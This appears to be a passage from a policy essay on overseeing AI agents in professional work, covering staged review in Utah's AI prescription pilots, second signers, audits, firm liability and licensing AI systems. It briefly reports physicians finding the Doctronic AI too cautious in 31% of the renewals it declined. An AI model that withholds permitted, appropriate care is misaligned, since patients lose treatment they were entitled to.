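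A city could protect refusals better by requiring developers to disclose any engineer who had declined the same design, along with the written reasons. The next engineer would then know what to check, and developers would find it harder to shop around for a signature. But a refusal would also become a powerful threat, which an unscrupulous engineer could use to demand a higher fee. A timid engineer might sign to avoid being sued over the delay.

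### Loosening the review in stages

Regulators can also start with strict review and relax it as results come in, as Utah is trying with prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. Adult patients answer questions, scan their faces from five angles, and receive a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The app refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes the company's stages.

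| Patients | Minimum length | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | Eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. So physicians spend the most time on review when people know least about the system, and the company can't relax the review on its own.

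The early stages are small, however. By the sampling arithmetic auditors use, finding no serious events in 100 patients is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The final stage could also miss mistakes that cause no side effects. If ten of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong in this way, the 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time, which may be acceptable for acne cream.

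An older Utah pilot shows that whether an AI meets an agreement target can depend on how agreement is counted. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Healthesystems reports that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, although other accounts of the later stages differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. That rate would fail Nolla's 95% test. However, when the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second one looked at the case. Counting approvals by either physician, the rate was 97%, which would pass.

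These physicians worked for Doctronic, so Utah has started an independent review. The physicians also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and a founder said the company could tune it to approve more. That would be reasonable, but as with a change to a drug's manufacturing process, the earlier results would be weaker evidence about the current system. A strict version of staged review would send a retuned system back a stage. Seven months after launch, Doctronic was at least still in its first stage.

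The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In an April letter, it urged the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians also objected to letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

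A city that wanted to loosen its review of agents' drainage designs would need the engineering board's agreement from the start, because the board could still discipline the engineers who sealed the designs. The city would also have to wait years for failures to appear, whereas a bad acne prescription may cause a rash within days.

### Second signers and outside checks

In the Doctronic results, the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, and so could add approvals but not reverse any. A second signer has to review approved work to catch errors in it, as Nolla's second physician does.

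A one-hour check of the inputs by a second engineer is a better use of time than a second full check of the drainage design, which would take another ten hours. With the earlier figures, the one-hour check would cut the share of serious errors missed from 20% to 12%, if the two engineers tended to miss different things. The real gain is probably smaller, because both would begin with the paved area. It helps if the second engineer comes from another firm and doesn't see the first one's notes.

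Each engineer may also relax because of the other. A city could reduce this risk by choosing designs at random for a second review once the first engineer has sealed them. Suppose an outside engineer fully rechecks one design in 20. For 40 designs a week, this takes 20 hours, or half of one engineer's time. At $150 an hour, a levy of $75 per design would pay for it.

In a small city, the auditor may know the engineer and expect the engineer to audit their own work next month. An auditor from elsewhere would be more independent but less familiar with local soil. The city could also give auditors a few designs with known errors to find out how much they miss.

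Utah has a form of outside checking. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla allows auditors vetted by the office to examine patient data with the names removed.

### What the firm should answer for

The firm chooses the agents, decides when to update them, and sets the number of designs due each week. If only the signing engineer answers for errors, the firm has little reason to make those choices carefully.

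In May 2025, according to Dechert's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Authorizes UK's First AI-Based Law Firm*, the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts in the small claims court. The SRA holds named solicitors ultimately responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported that the team had about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister.

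If the firm grows, those solicitors may end up vouching for the system more than for individual letters. The SRA made that less risky by approving a narrow service. The system can't propose case law, so it can't cite an invented precedent. The firm must carry insurance, and it supervises claims more closely during the launch. The system also needs the client's approval before each step, but that is only a partial check. A plumber chasing a £900 bill can confirm that the customer hasn't paid, but not that the claim form is legally sound.

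Utah places more responsibility on the company. Its agreement makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of use for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

Large firms tend to divide responsibility further. At PwC Singapore, where agents draft sections of internal reports, one person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, and an AI team builds and monitors the system. Staff check the drafts they use. This gives each duty to people with the skills for it, but if an outdated template puts a wrong figure into a report, each group could plausibly blame another.

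In drainage work, the firm could pay all the damages from a bad design, while the engineer answers to the licensing board for whether the certificate is true. The firm would lose money if overloading its engineer led to a bad design, and the engineer would still risk losing their licence if they invented a measurement. An engineer who never pays damages might care less about errors outside the certificate, but insurance already covers most of those damages for many engineers.

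### Cost, and where reviewers come from

A ten-hour check, a one-hour second check and the audit levy come to $1,725 per design at $150 an hour. Eighty hours of human design work cost $12,000 at the same rate, so the developer saves about 86%, before paying for the agents. But a rival could seal the design after an hour for $150, so a careful firm would keep losing bids to careless ones unless the city or the board required everyone to do the checks.

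Drainage consultants probably won't run short of reviewers at first, because even this much checking takes far fewer engineers than the design work used to. Mathematics has a more immediate shortage, because only a handful of specialists may be able to judge a manuscript that comes without proof code.

The drainage firm's shortage would come later, when today's engineers retire. US states generally require about four years of supervised experience for an engineering licence, and juniors get much of it from calculations that agents now do. IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work, and may be unable to do critical work by hand if the agents fail. It advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough practice to keep them. Reading agents' designs is unlikely to be enough practice, since someone who has never placed a pond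 may not notice when one is in the wrong place.

The firm could have juniors design two of the week's 40 subdivisions by hand, without seeing the agents' version, and compare the results. At 80 hours per design, this would employ four juniors. If they earn $60 an hour, it adds $240 to the price of each of the 40 designs. It would also test the agents, because a large difference in pipe sizes means either the junior or the agents made a mistake. At first it would usually be the junior, and a senior engineer would have to spend time finding out which. Some of those juniors would later leave for firms that had trained nobody, so few firms are likely to do this voluntarily.

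### Licensing the AI instead

If agents keep improving and reviewers become scarce, a legislature might prefer to license the AI and drop the human signature. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect done this for prescription renewals by "giving something that is not human a medical license" (quoted in Sunil). Bressman and other experts don't necessarily object, but they want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. Utah's agreement with Nolla says that it is not an endorsement.

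The case for licensing AI agents is good. Examiners could test a drainage-design agent on thousands of old subdivisions, far more than any engineer faces in an exam. The licence could cover only flat sites below a certain size. Revoking it would stop every copy of the agent at once, and a company with a thousand customers might fear that more than an engineer fears a licensing board.

A regulator might fear it too if half the city's building projects depended on the system. Each new version would need another exam, because otherwise the licence would apply to a system that no longer existed. Any blind spot in the system would affect every subdivision it designed, whereas 80 engineers would make different mistakes.

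A licence backed by the company's liability could work fairly soon for acne creams, where the task is narrow and harm usually shows quickly. Such a licence is much harder to rely on for a culvert that may not flood for 30 years, because by then the model will be gone and the company may be too.
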